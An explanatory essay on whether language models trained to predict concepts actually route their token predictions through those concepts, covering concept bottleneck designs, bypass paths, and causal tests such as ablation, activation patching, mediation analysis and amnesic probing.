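# Do language models compute through the concepts they predict?

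## What is a predicted concept channel, and what would it mean to compute through it?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in a passage it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train it on this task, called next-token prediction, by running it on a great deal of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't push the network to organise its calculations around ideas a person would recognise. The numbers inside the network also come without labels.

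Several research groups now train language models to predict concepts alongside tokens. A concept here is a unit of meaning, such as "legal language", tied to a variable inside the model. Some concepts have human names, while others are unnamed codes that the network learns by itself. The concept channel is the part of the model that holds the predicted concepts and passes them on towards the output. A model may predict "legal language" correctly but choose the word "defendant" by some other path, in which case the predicted concept does not explain the word, even though it seems to.

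### Hidden states, logits and where concepts come from

At each token position a language model holds a vector, the hidden state, written $h$. Layer after layer updates it with information from the rest of the passage. In the last step the model compares the final $h$ with a fixed vector $W_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the comparison is

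$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y .$$

The score $\ell_y$ is the logit of token $y$. The softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities, and raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7. In an ordinary model, whatever the network has computed about the passage affects the next token only through $h$.

Annotation is one source of concepts. People, or another language model, tag passages with names, and the network learns to predict the tags. The other common source is a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, use a version with two steps:

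$$c = \mathrm{TopK}(E(h)), \qquad \hat h = D(c).$$

The encoder $E$ maps $h$ to a high-dimensional vector, TopK sets all but the $K$ largest entries to zero, and the decoder $D$ uses the remaining entries to produce $\hat h$, a reconstruction of $h$. Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. Because so few entries remain, each must carry a lot of information about $h$, and researchers interpret the active ones as concepts. They name these concepts afterwards, if at all. Madsen and colleagues object that researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to a model that has already been trained, so its features may describe the hidden state well without being the variables the model computes with.

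### The original concept bottleneck

The idea of sending a prediction through concepts on purpose is older than its use in language models. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked with images. One of their tasks was to grade knee arthritis from x-rays, with ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space as the concepts. The other was to name the species of a bird, out of 200, from 112 attributes such as wing colour. Their model has two parts in a row. A function $g$ maps the input $x$ to the predicted concepts $\hat c$, and a function $f$ maps those to the label:

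$$\hat y = f(\hat c), \qquad \hat c = g(x).$$

They built one by taking an ordinary image network, resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, and adding a training loss that pulls each unit towards its annotated value. The function $f$ never receives the image.

They trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, $f$ learns from the true concept values and receives predicted ones only at test time. In the sequential version, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from its predictions. In the joint version, both learn together, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the label loss. Joint training lets the label loss change the predicted concept values, which is one way leakage can arise, where a concept variable carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

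The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy for the x-rays and reduced it somewhat for the birds. The joint model's typical error on the arthritis grade, a scale from 0 to 3, was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. It misclassified 19.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

In return, Koh and colleagues could intervene on individual findings. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that one value, and the grade changes accordingly. They simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with the annotated ones, and correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

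### Four wirings

A language model can be connected to its predicted concepts in at least four ways, and "the model predicts concepts" is true of all of them. As a running example, take a model that has processed the words "The judge sentenced the", gives "defendant" a logit of 4.0, and gives the concept "legal language" a value of 0.9. (The numbers are invented.)

**Side head.** A small layer reads the hidden state and outputs concept predictions. The token prediction takes no account of them:

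$$\hat c = g(h), \qquad \ell_y = h^\top W_y .$$

The direct route is the only one to the output, so setting "legal language" to zero or to a thousand leaves the logit for "defendant" at 4.0. Koh and colleagues trained an image model of this kind as a baseline and noted that editing its predicted concepts doesn't change the label. Yet that baseline had the lowest bird classification error of any model in their comparison, 16.2%. Learning to predict concepts had apparently improved the network's internal representation, even though the finished network didn't use the predictions. A better benchmark score after concept training is therefore not evidence that the output depends on the concepts.

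The closest thing to a predicted concept channel in language models is probably the training setup in *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025), where auxiliary heads read a shared hidden state. But those heads predict later tokens, not named concepts.

**Concepts mixed back in.** The model predicts concepts from the hidden state, turns them into a vector, and feeds that vector to its later layers together with the hidden state:

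$$\ell_y = F_y(h, \hat c), \qquad \hat c = g(h).$$

A bypass is a path from the hidden state to the output that does not go through the concept channel. The following three models each have a bypass alongside the path through the concepts. CoCoMix, the model of Tack and colleagues, inserts a concept vector after each hidden state, so the later layers process the sequence $(h_1, \hat c_1, \dots, h_t, \hat c_t)$. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model that adds the two instead, $\tilde h_t = h_t + b_t$, where $b_t$ comes from predicted concepts that each span several tokens and have no names. ConceptLM, from *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), supplies the same hidden states both to the module that predicts concepts and to the decoder that predicts tokens.

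In NCP-ArchPreview, $b_t$ is zero for the first few positions of every passage because no concept prediction is ready yet. The decoder must therefore be able to produce tokens from the bypass alone. In the running example, zeroing "legal language" might lower the logit of "defendant" from 4.0 to 1.0 or only to 3.99, and the architecture diagram is consistent with both.

**Concept layer with a residual term.** Here the model rewrites the hidden state, just before the output, as a sum of concept parts and a remainder. Steerling-8B, the model of Madsen and colleagues, uses

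$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u .$$

The vector $\hat k$ adds up the named concepts, each weighted by its predicted strength; $\hat u$ does the same for concepts that the model discovered without labels; and the residual term $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left. (It has nothing to do with a transformer's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.) Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens where most models predict the next one, but its last step is the same comparison with $W_y$, so each logit splits into three:

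$$\ell_y = \underbrace{\hat k^\top W_y}_{\text{named}} + \underbrace{\hat u^\top W_y}_{\text{discovered}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon^\top W_y}_{\text{residual}} .$$

The 4.0 for "defendant" might consist of 1.0 from concepts named by humans, 2.2 from discovered concepts that have no human names, and 0.8 from the residual term.

The split is exact by definition. Substituting the formula for $\varepsilon$ into the formula for $\bar h$ cancels the concept parts and leaves $\bar h = h$. The equation would hold even if the concept predictions were worthless, because $\varepsilon$ would make up the difference. For the same reason, an edit to $\hat k$ reaches the output only if $\varepsilon$ stays at its old value, since recomputing $\varepsilon$ after the edit would undo the change. Madsen and colleagues know that the residual term could absorb most of the prediction, so they randomly drop it during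 training to discourage this.

**Closed bottleneck.** The output depends on the hidden state through the predicted concepts and in no other way:

$$\ell_y = f_y(\hat c), \qquad \hat c = g(h).$$

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, put a language model in front of the original design to classify text. A pretrained language model encodes the text, a layer converts the encoding into scores for a few hundred named concepts, and a linear layer computes the class from those scores. When the researchers switched off the concept "Overpriced" in a model that classified restaurant and shop reviews, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model labeled 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as containing a complaint about price. That second model may have mislabeled the rest, or the "Overpriced" variable may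 have responded to something else in them.

The design is hard to apply to open-ended text because no list of named concepts covers everything that determines the next word. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, and their text generator therefore has a layer of unlabelled units beside the concepts, which makes it more like Steerling-8B than like their classifier. They also warn that the final layer may rely on the unlabelled units so heavily that the concepts stop mattering. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) also gives the incompleteness of named concepts as the reason for including an "unknown" part. A text model can come closer to a closed bottleneck if its concepts don't need names. *Codebook Features* (2023) describes replacing a layer's activations with a sparse combination of learned code vectors, although in a transformer the residual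 connections still carry information around any single codebook.

### Routing as a causal claim

To say that a model computes through its concepts is to make a claim about cause and effect inside the network. Write the logit as $\ell_y(\hat c, r)$, where $r$ stands for everything else that reaches the output, including any bypass. Change the concept prediction from $\hat c$ to $\hat c'$, hold $r$ fixed, and take the difference:

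$$\Delta \ell_y = \ell_y(\hat c', r) - \ell_y(\hat c, r).$$

If no possible change to the concepts would change the output, the output does not depend on them. Otherwise, the important question is how much it depends on them.

The most important condition in this definition is that $r$ stays fixed. In normal use, the concept prediction and the hidden state vary together because the model computes the prediction from the hidden state. Legal passages produce both a high value for "legal language" and a high logit for "defendant", and they would also do so in a model with a side head.

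The architecture alone settles the answer only for the side head and the closed bottleneck. With a side head, $\Delta\ell_y$ is always zero. In a closed bottleneck, any difference between two outputs has to come from a difference in the concepts, though a particular concept may still have no weight. In the two designs between them, training determines how much each open route contributes to the output, so the contribution has to be measured.

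The claim is that the model's output depends on its predicted concepts, not that those concepts cause the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis without causing it. Changing the model's predicted value for swelling can change the grade it assigns, even though changing a patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

Monitoring or editing a model through its concept channel requires this dependence. A developer who checks the channel for toxic content learns about the text the model will produce only to the extent that the two are connected. If they are connected only because both come from the same hidden state, the connection can fail on an unusual input. The requirement is stricter for editing, because lowering a "toxic" value does nothing if the model produces its words through the bypass. Koh and colleagues point out that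 a side channel can undermine even edits that have some effect, because it may carry its own version of the concept the user has just changed.

### Whether the name is right

Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the variables it cites help compute the output and it predicts how much changing them will change the output. They require the predicted and observed changes in a logit to agree within a stated tolerance. They also allow only the kinds of changes that training has prepared the model for, since very unnatural values can produce effects that reveal nothing about how the model normally works. Semantic faithfulness is whether the human description of a variable correctly states what it encodes. Their example is a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. An explanation that cites this variable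 may perfectly predict the effect of every edit, but it will still mislead readers about why the model answered as it did.

They place one more requirement under the semantic heading, coverage, which means that the cited variables must together account for at least a set share of the prediction. Coverage fits awkwardly under that heading. A perfectly accurate report from a concept layer could show that its named concepts supplied only 2% of a logit. Each statement about a concept would be causally faithful, but the model would hardly be computing through its concepts. In judging whether a model computes through its concepts, that share matters as much as the accuracy of the report.

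A concept bottleneck model computes its output only through its concept variables, but those variables can fail to represent the concepts they are named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) analyzed which parts of the input the concept predictions respond to, and reports that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Koh and colleagues had already found a related failure in one x-ray model, which they trained jointly on clinical findings and grades with $\lambda = 0.01$, so that the grade counted for far more than the findings. Every grade was still computed only from the ten concept variables, but replacing the predicted findings with the radiologists' own readings slightly increased the error.

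## Which experiments can tell whether the output depends on the predicted concepts?

Take a model with a single hidden feature $h$, which is 1 in legal passages and 0 in all others. The model predicts the concept "legal language" by copying that feature, so $c = h$, and it scores the word "defendant" as

$$y = 0.2c + 0.8h .$$

The concept prediction is correct for every passage. When $h$ goes from 0 to 1, the score rises by 1.0, but only 0.2 of that passes through the concept and the other 0.8 through the bypass.

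Observing the model without intervening cannot show how the weight is split between $c$ and $h$, because the two are always equal. $y = c$ and $y = h$ would give the same scores for every passage, and so would any other pair of weights that add up to 1. Concept accuracy, the rate at which predictions match annotations, is 100% for all of them. To tell these models apart, a researcher has to set $c$ or $h$ by hand so that they differ.

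Causal models have a notation for this, the do-operator. As Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, explain it, $do(c \leftarrow 0)$ forces $c$ to 0, cuts it off from whatever normally determines it, and leaves the rest of the system alone. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that the researcher knows every parameter, can read every variable and can run long chains of interventions quickly. For a legal passage, the small model responds like this:

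| Intervention | $c$ | $h$ in the bypass | $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Set the concept to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Set the bypass to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Force the concept to 10 | 10 | 1 | 2.8 | +1.8 |

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through some intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that goes around it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias in language models, with single neurons, attention heads and whole layers as mediators. (An attention head is a component that moves information between token positions.)

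Here the mediator is the concept. Write $Y(h, c)$ for the output and $c(h)$ for the concept value that the model predicts from $h$. When the feature changes from $h$ to $h'$, the three effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(h', c(h')) - Y(h, c(h)),\\
\text{direct} &= Y(h', c(h)) - Y(h, c(h)),\\
\text{indirect} &= Y(h, c(h')) - Y(h, c(h)).
\end{aligned}$$

The direct effect is how much the output changes when we change the feature but hold the concept at its old value. The indirect effect is how much it changes when we hold the feature at its old value but let the concept change. When $h$ goes from 0 to 1 in the small model, the total effect is 1.0, the direct effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.2.

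They add up because $y$ is a plain weighted sum. Suppose the output were $y = c \cdot h$ instead. The total effect would still be 1, but changing either factor alone would leave the product at 0, so the direct and indirect effects would both be 0. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes this weakness: with the indirect effect defined as above, only linear models are sure to decompose properly. It measures the indirect effect from the other end, after the feature has changed:

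$$\text{total indirect} = Y(h', c(h')) - Y(h', c(h)).$$

This quantity and the direct effect always sum to the total effect. For the product, the whole effect of 1 counts as indirect. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) uses the opposite pairing, which keeps the original indirect effect and measures the direct effect with the concept held at its changed value. These also sum exactly to the total, but the whole effect of 1 is attributed to the bypass. So when the concept and the bypass interact, no single number is the concept's share. The two versions give a range, and it's worth reporting both.

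### Removing the channel, removing the bypass

Ablating the concept channel tests whether it is necessary for the output. A researcher runs the model on a passage, records the output, replaces the concept values with neutral ones and recomputes everything downstream. The researcher then measures the change in a logit or in the model's loss on the real next token. In the small model, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.8, so 0.2 of the score for this output on this passage depended on the channel.

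If the score doesn't fall, the conclusion is much less clear, because the output may not use what the channel carries, or the bypass may carry a good enough copy. For example, a model that computes $y = \max(c, h)$ keeps its score of 1 when either route alone is set to 0. Either route is enough on its own, so an experiment on only the channel would wrongly suggest that the output doesn't use it.

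Ablating the bypass tests whether the predicted concepts are sufficient to produce the output. The researcher lets the model predict its concepts from the intact hidden state, stores them, and then removes the bypass. Removing the hidden state first would also remove the concepts predicted from it. With the bypass removed, the small model keeps 0.2 of its score. The corresponding experiment in Steerling-8B removes the residual term $\varepsilon$. To test the named concepts alone, it also removes the discovered concepts.

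A good score after this ablation is strong evidence that the model can compute through the concepts, but not that it normally does, since the $\max$ model would also score well. A sharp drop in the score can be weak evidence about the concepts in a model such as CoCoMix, where the hidden states bypass them. The later layers have always received those states, so deleting them would probably ruin the text whatever the concepts contributed. Replacing them with the hidden states from a different passage is less destructive, and lets the researcher see which passage the output follows.

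### The interchange test

The interchange test uses two passages, a base and a source. The researcher runs both, then reruns the base with the source's concept values and everything else unchanged. With a legal base and a non-legal source, $c$ becomes 0 while $h$ stays at 1, and the score drops from 1.0 to 0.8. Replacing the whole passage would lower the score to 0, so 20% of the total effect passes through the concept.

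Interpretability researchers call this operation activation patching when they apply it to any internal state of a network. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain that, in the terms of mediation analysis, the effect of patching a site is the indirect effect of the input through that site. They also prove that patching must reproduce the total effect exactly at what they call a complete cut, where every path from the input to the output runs through the patched states. The last hidden state before the output is one example.

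Their result gives the test two reference points. Swapping all the concepts moves the output 100% of the way to the source's in a closed bottleneck, where every path from input to output passes through the channel, and 0% with a side head. For the same reason, swapping the channel and the bypass together must reproduce the source's output, and if it doesn't, the code has missed a path.

Swapping predicted concepts at a single token position can miss much of the effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of film reviews that differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. Patching the states at either word in an early layer moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, since the output could still draw on the other word. If a model predicts concepts at every position, the experiment needs to swap them at every position.

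In causal abstraction, a more general framework, the researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the network's supposed computation, here "passage → concept → word". Swaps inside the network should then have the same consequences as the matching swaps in the causal model. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs in which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. This score applies a threshold, which can hide the size of an effect. Suppose the small model outputs "defendant" whenever $y$ exceeds 0.5. Swapping in a non-legal concept leaves $y$ at 0.8, so the word stays the same and the accuracy is 0%. If the weights were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the same swap would bring $y$ down to 0.4 and the accuracy would be 100%. In both cases only part of the effect goes through the concept, which the change in the logit would have shown.

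### Editing one concept

An edit changes one concept to a chosen value and holds the others fixed. It can test an explanation that makes numerical predictions. If the explanation gives "legal language" a weight of 0.2, changing $c$ from 1 to 10 should add $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ to the score, and it does. Madsen and colleagues require this agreement between predicted and observed changes.

But 1.8 is more than the total effect of turning a passage legal, which is 1.0. Someone who saw only the edit might overestimate how much the concept normally affects the output. The edit shows that the output depends on $c$ and how strongly it responds to a given change in $c$. The normal effect also depends on how far $c$ normally moves, and $c$ never leaves the range from 0 to 1. For the same reason, successful steering is weak evidence about how much a model ordinarily uses a concept.

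A single edit can give a misleading result even within the normal range. Suppose the model has two copies of the concept, both equal to 1, and computes $y = 0.7c_1 - 0.5c_2 + 0.8h$. Setting $c_1$ to 0 lowers the score by 0.7, but setting both copies to 0 lowers it by only 0.2. It is therefore better to swap the whole channel first. Edits can then show how the effect divides among concepts.

Any sufficiently large change to a hidden state is likely to change the output, so the edit also needs a comparison. Madsen and colleagues cite a finding that random baselines matched fully trained sparse autoencoders on tests of causal editing. The control is to edit randomly chosen concepts, with every edit scaled to move the hidden state the same distance, and check whether editing "legal language" changes the probabilities of legal words more than the random edits do.

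### Values that never occur in normal use

If a concept runs from 0 to 1, setting its component to zero still gives the model information, so it is not the same as removing the component. For a concept such as "legal", for example, zero means "this passage is not legal".

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the common kinds of ablation on one scale. They gave four language models statements to judge true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. If such a neuron has the value $a$ for one statement and $a'$ for its partner, then replacing it with any value $v$ amounts to a dose

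$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a .$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the neutral midpoint, and $-1$ sets it to the partner's value. For "legal language" in a legal passage, $m$ is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is $-1$, so zero ablation is a dose of $-1$, a complete reversal, and forcing the concept to 10 is a dose of 19.

Mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average, is close to neutral overall, but Ahmad and colleagues found that its dose can be extreme for individual pairs. The dose is calculated by dividing by the contrast $\Delta$, so it is large when a pair's two values are close together. The usual remedy is resample ablation, which takes the value from another real input. This guarantees a value that the model really produces, but the dose still depends on which input is the donor. McGrath and colleagues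 used 15 donors for each prompt because single donors gave widely varying results. A careful version of the test would use many donors and report the doses along with the effects.

The components that Ahmad and colleagues measured responded almost linearly between $-1$ and $+1$, but the response levelled off beyond a full reversal. We therefore can't estimate the effect of a small edit by scaling down the effect of a huge one.

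Resampling doesn't solve the whole problem, because it can combine values that are natural individually but never occur together. The model has always computed $c$ from $h$, so a legal $h$ has never come with a non-legal $c$. Suppose a mismatch model computes $y = h + (c - h)^2$. In normal use, the second term is zero and the output is just $h$. Swapping in a different concept raises the score by 1, but only because $c$ and $h$ no longer match, which has nothing to do with legal language. Running each pair in both directions distinguishes this reaction from a real effect of the concept. In the original model, a swap from legal to non-legal lowers the score by $0.2$ and the opposite swap raises it by $0.2$. In the mismatch model, both swaps raise it by $1$.

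### Later layers that compensate

McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention layer at a time and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's preferred token. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased layer 20's contribution. They also found that some late layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. The two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same compensation for single attention heads and on a wider range of text, but describes it as noisy and imperfect.

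If a later layer compensates only when a concept is missing, an ablation test can miss a real dependence on that concept. Suppose the intact model gets 0.2 of its score from $c$, and a later layer does nothing in normal use but adds 0.2 whenever $c$ is missing from a legal passage. Ablating $c$ then leaves the score unchanged.

Now suppose the later layer always contributes $-0.15c$. The intact score is $0.2 - 0.15 + 0.8 = 0.85$, and without the concept it is 0.8. The small drop of 0.05 is correct this time, because the later layer was cancelling most of the concept's contribution before the intervention.

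Ahmad and colleagues argue that what others call self-repair is this constant opposition. They measured 81 components downstream of their verdict neurons, and 68 responded linearly to changes in dose. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, meaning they worked against the verdict neurons. One counterweight in a Qwen model went from lowering the correct verdict by 5.7 to raising it by 8.7 as the signal weakened and reversed. The linear responses are good evidence that these components don't switch on only after damage. But the experiments cover only one true-or-false task at one token position and a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, and the researchers selected components whose weights already favoured truth-related words. We don't know whether open-ended text generation works the same way.

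The control is to measure the ablation twice. First the later layers respond freely, which gives the total effect of removing the concept. Then the researcher freezes them at the values they had in the intact run:

$$\text{frozen effect} = Y(do(c = c', M = m)) - Y .$$

$M$ stands for all the other variables and $m$ for their original values. McGrath and colleagues call this the direct effect, meaning the effect that goes straight from the ablated component to the output, but in the mediation formulas above, the direct effect is the one that bypasses the concept. A large gap between the two results means later layers are offsetting the change. Steerling-8B avoids this problem within a single forward pass because only a linear comparison with the token vectors follows its concept layer, whereas CoCoMix and NCP-ArchPreview have whole layers after theirs.

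### A residual term that cancels the edit

Recomputing the residual term after an edit can make a test misleading, because it cancels the edit's effect on the output. We can write the small model as $y = 0.2c + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = h - 0.2c$. For a legal passage, $\varepsilon$ is 0.8. Setting $c$ to 0 while keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.8 lowers the score to 0.8, as before. But if the code runs the layer again after the edit, it computes $\varepsilon = 1 - 0 = 1$, and the score returns to 1.0. Setting $c$ to 10 gives $\varepsilon = -1$ and the same score, so the concept would seem to have no influence at any value.

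The code therefore has to reuse the stored $\varepsilon$ from the unedited run. Editing before the concept layer creates a different problem. Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling-8B by adding the concept's direction to the hidden state over several layers before the concept layer. This can change the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual term together, so we can't tell how much of the resulting change in the text passed through the named concept.

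### Directions that open a dormant path

Sometimes researchers don't patch a whole component. They search for a direction within it that seems to carry a concept, and patch only that. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can produce an effect the network doesn't normally have. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and combines them:

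$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x .$$

The input affects the output only through $h_3$. The first number varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0.

With a base input of 0 and a source input of 1, patching along the direction that points equally towards $h_1$ and $h_2$ moves the base state along that direction until it matches the source's position on it. The state becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the source's output even though $h_3$ never changed. The patch converted variation in the disconnected number into activity on the dormant one.

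Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go to a store and one gives something to the other. They applied distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer in the intended way, to one of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each position separately). Patching the trained direction removed 46.7% of the logit gap between the two names. Patching the entire MLP layer, which contains that direction, widened the gap by 8%. They then deleted the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. If the direction were a real path, the deletion would not have changed the effect of patching it, but the effect fell to 13.5%.

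Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers reject the dormant-path reading. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their toy network, the labels depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer's axes can turn the misleading direction into the real path. They think real networks are different, because such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

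Comparing a part's effect with that of the whole component is useful whichever interpretation is right. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching along the misleading direction and patching $h_3$ each change the output by $+1$. Patching along the remaining direction, which points towards $h_1$ and away from $h_2$, changes it by $-1$. These effects sum to $+1$, the effect of the whole.

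They also show that the usual training objective produces much of the excess, because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a direction trained with that objective moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. A result that Makelov and colleagues present as a success also shows some excess. Their direction in GPT-2's main hidden state removed 140.7% of the gap between the names, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

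For a concept channel, the matching control is to swap the whole channel at the same place. If swapping only part of it has a larger effect, that effect is suspect. Even without a trained direction, a researcher can similarly inflate the effect by editing thousands of concepts and reporting the ones that changed the output most. Choosing the concepts on one set of passages and measuring their effects on another reduces this inflation.

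### Ablation during training and ablation at inference

In machine learning papers, "ablation" can also mean training one model with a component and another without it, then comparing their scores. This shows whether the component helped the model learn, but it gives little evidence about what the trained model uses to compute its output.

Ablation by retraining and ablation at inference can disagree in either direction. If the small model is retrained without its concept, it can learn $y = h$ and lose no accuracy, even though 0.2 of the original model's score passes through $c$. Conversely, the side-head image model of Koh and colleagues had lower error than a model trained without concepts, although its label never depended on the concepts it predicted. Testing whether a model's output depends on its concepts therefore requires ablating them at inference in that same model.

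A comparison between separately trained models also has to control for size. In the experiments of Madsen and colleagues, the concept module made up about 89% of all parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in Steerling-8B. Adding such a module makes a small model much larger, which could improve it regardless of the concepts. A fair comparison would give the model without the module equally many parameters in some other form. Training a model with an identical concept module on shuffled labels would also show whether the content of the concepts matters or only the extra capacity.

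Dropping a component at random during training can also make later ablations of it valid. Madsen and colleagues apply dropout to the residual term $\varepsilon$, so the model has trained on some states with part of it missing. But standard dropout zeroes a random selection of a vector's entries. If they used that form, the model may have had little or no training with the entire residual term missing, and a poor score after removing it at inference could partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

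## Can a model predict its concepts accurately and not use them?

It can, and building such a model takes only a few lines of code. Take any trained language model, freeze its weights, and train a small network $g$ to predict named concepts from the hidden state. Then connect those predictions to the output:

$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y + \hat c^\top V_y, \qquad \hat c = g(h).$$

The vector $V_y$ holds one weight per concept for token $y$. If every $V_y$ is zero, each logit is the same as it would be without the concepts, and swapping in the concepts of another passage doesn't change it. A diagram of this model would still show an arrow from the concepts to the logits.

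Concept accuracy depends on $h$ and $g$, neither of which involves $V_y$. The predictions can therefore be as accurate as the hidden state allows and still have no effect on the text. If the developer replaced the zeros in $V_y$ with large random numbers, the text would become incoherent, but the accuracy would stay the same. So even a very high accuracy score doesn't show that the predictions affect the output.

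A model can also predict a concept inaccurately and still use it. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model that wrongly detects neckties in photographs of celebrities and still uses the detection to tell men from women.

### Why training can end up near zero

Nobody sets the weights to zero on purpose, but the token loss gives training little reason to move them away from it. The model computes $\hat c$ from $h$, so anyone who knows $h$ already knows $\hat c$:

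$$p(y \mid h, \hat c) = p(y \mid h).$$

If the layers that receive $h$ are flexible enough, they can predict the next token equally well with or without the concept predictions. The concept loss doesn't make them use these predictions either, because it only measures how well $\hat c$ matches the labels.

In the small model from the previous section, the starting weights determine whether the model uses the concept. The model computes $y = w_c c + w_h h$ and learns both weights by gradient descent, with $h$ as the target. As long as $c$ equals $h$, both weights receive the same gradient. If both start at 0, both end at 0.5. If the concept is added to a model that has already learned $w_h = 1$, $w_c$ starts at 0 and stays there because the error is already zero. The two trained models have the same concept accuracy and the same outputs, although only the first uses $c$ to compute $y$.

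A slightly inaccurate concept does worse. Suppose $c$ differs from $h$ in 10% of passages and the two weights sum to 1. The mean squared error is then

$$0.1\,w_c^2,$$

which is smallest at $w_c = 0$. The concept is 90% accurate, and the best thing training can do with it is ignore it.

In a real model, a concept head may combine clues scattered across the hidden state. This saves later layers from doing the same work, so the token loss favours using the head's output. Developers can also make the bypass unreliable during training, as Madsen and colleagues do by applying dropout to the residual term. Choosing relevant concepts does not by itself ensure that a model uses them. CoCoMix's labels are the concepts that most influenced another model's predictions, but the new model can still predict them and rely on its hidden states instead. Only measurements on a given model can show how much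 any of this increases its use of the concepts it predicts.

### Information that is present but unused

Researchers met this problem earlier with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a finished model's hidden states to predict a property such as the tense of a verb. For years, many papers took an accurate probe as evidence that the model "knows" the property and uses it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that inference by making a property useless. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using versions of the training data in which a property, such as tense, never varied and so couldn't help separate one answer from another. Probes still recovered the property from the trained models. The researchers traced much of this to the pretrained word vectors, which encoded the property before the models learned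 the task. The models also encoded properties well above chance when the researchers had added them to the data as random noise.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT, a model that fills in missing words, uses the properties that can be detected in its hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could find the property. They then measured how much worse BERT's word predictions had become. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. How well a classifier could detect a property did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt the predictions.

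Amnesic probing is a better test than probing, but it can show that a model uses information about a concept without showing that the model uses its own prediction of that concept. In the model with $V_y = 0$, deleting the "legal language" information from the hidden state might strongly affect whether the model chooses "defendant", because the model uses that information through the bypass, even though the concept head's prediction has no effect on the choice.

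Madsen and colleagues cite both papers as a reason to build concepts into the model, and they note that a probe can predict a property perfectly even if the model doesn't use that property. Likewise, a built-in concept head can be accurate even if the model doesn't use its concepts, as long as information can reach the output without passing through them. Their architecture adds an inspectable weight from each concept to each token, but the head's accuracy doesn't depend on that weight.

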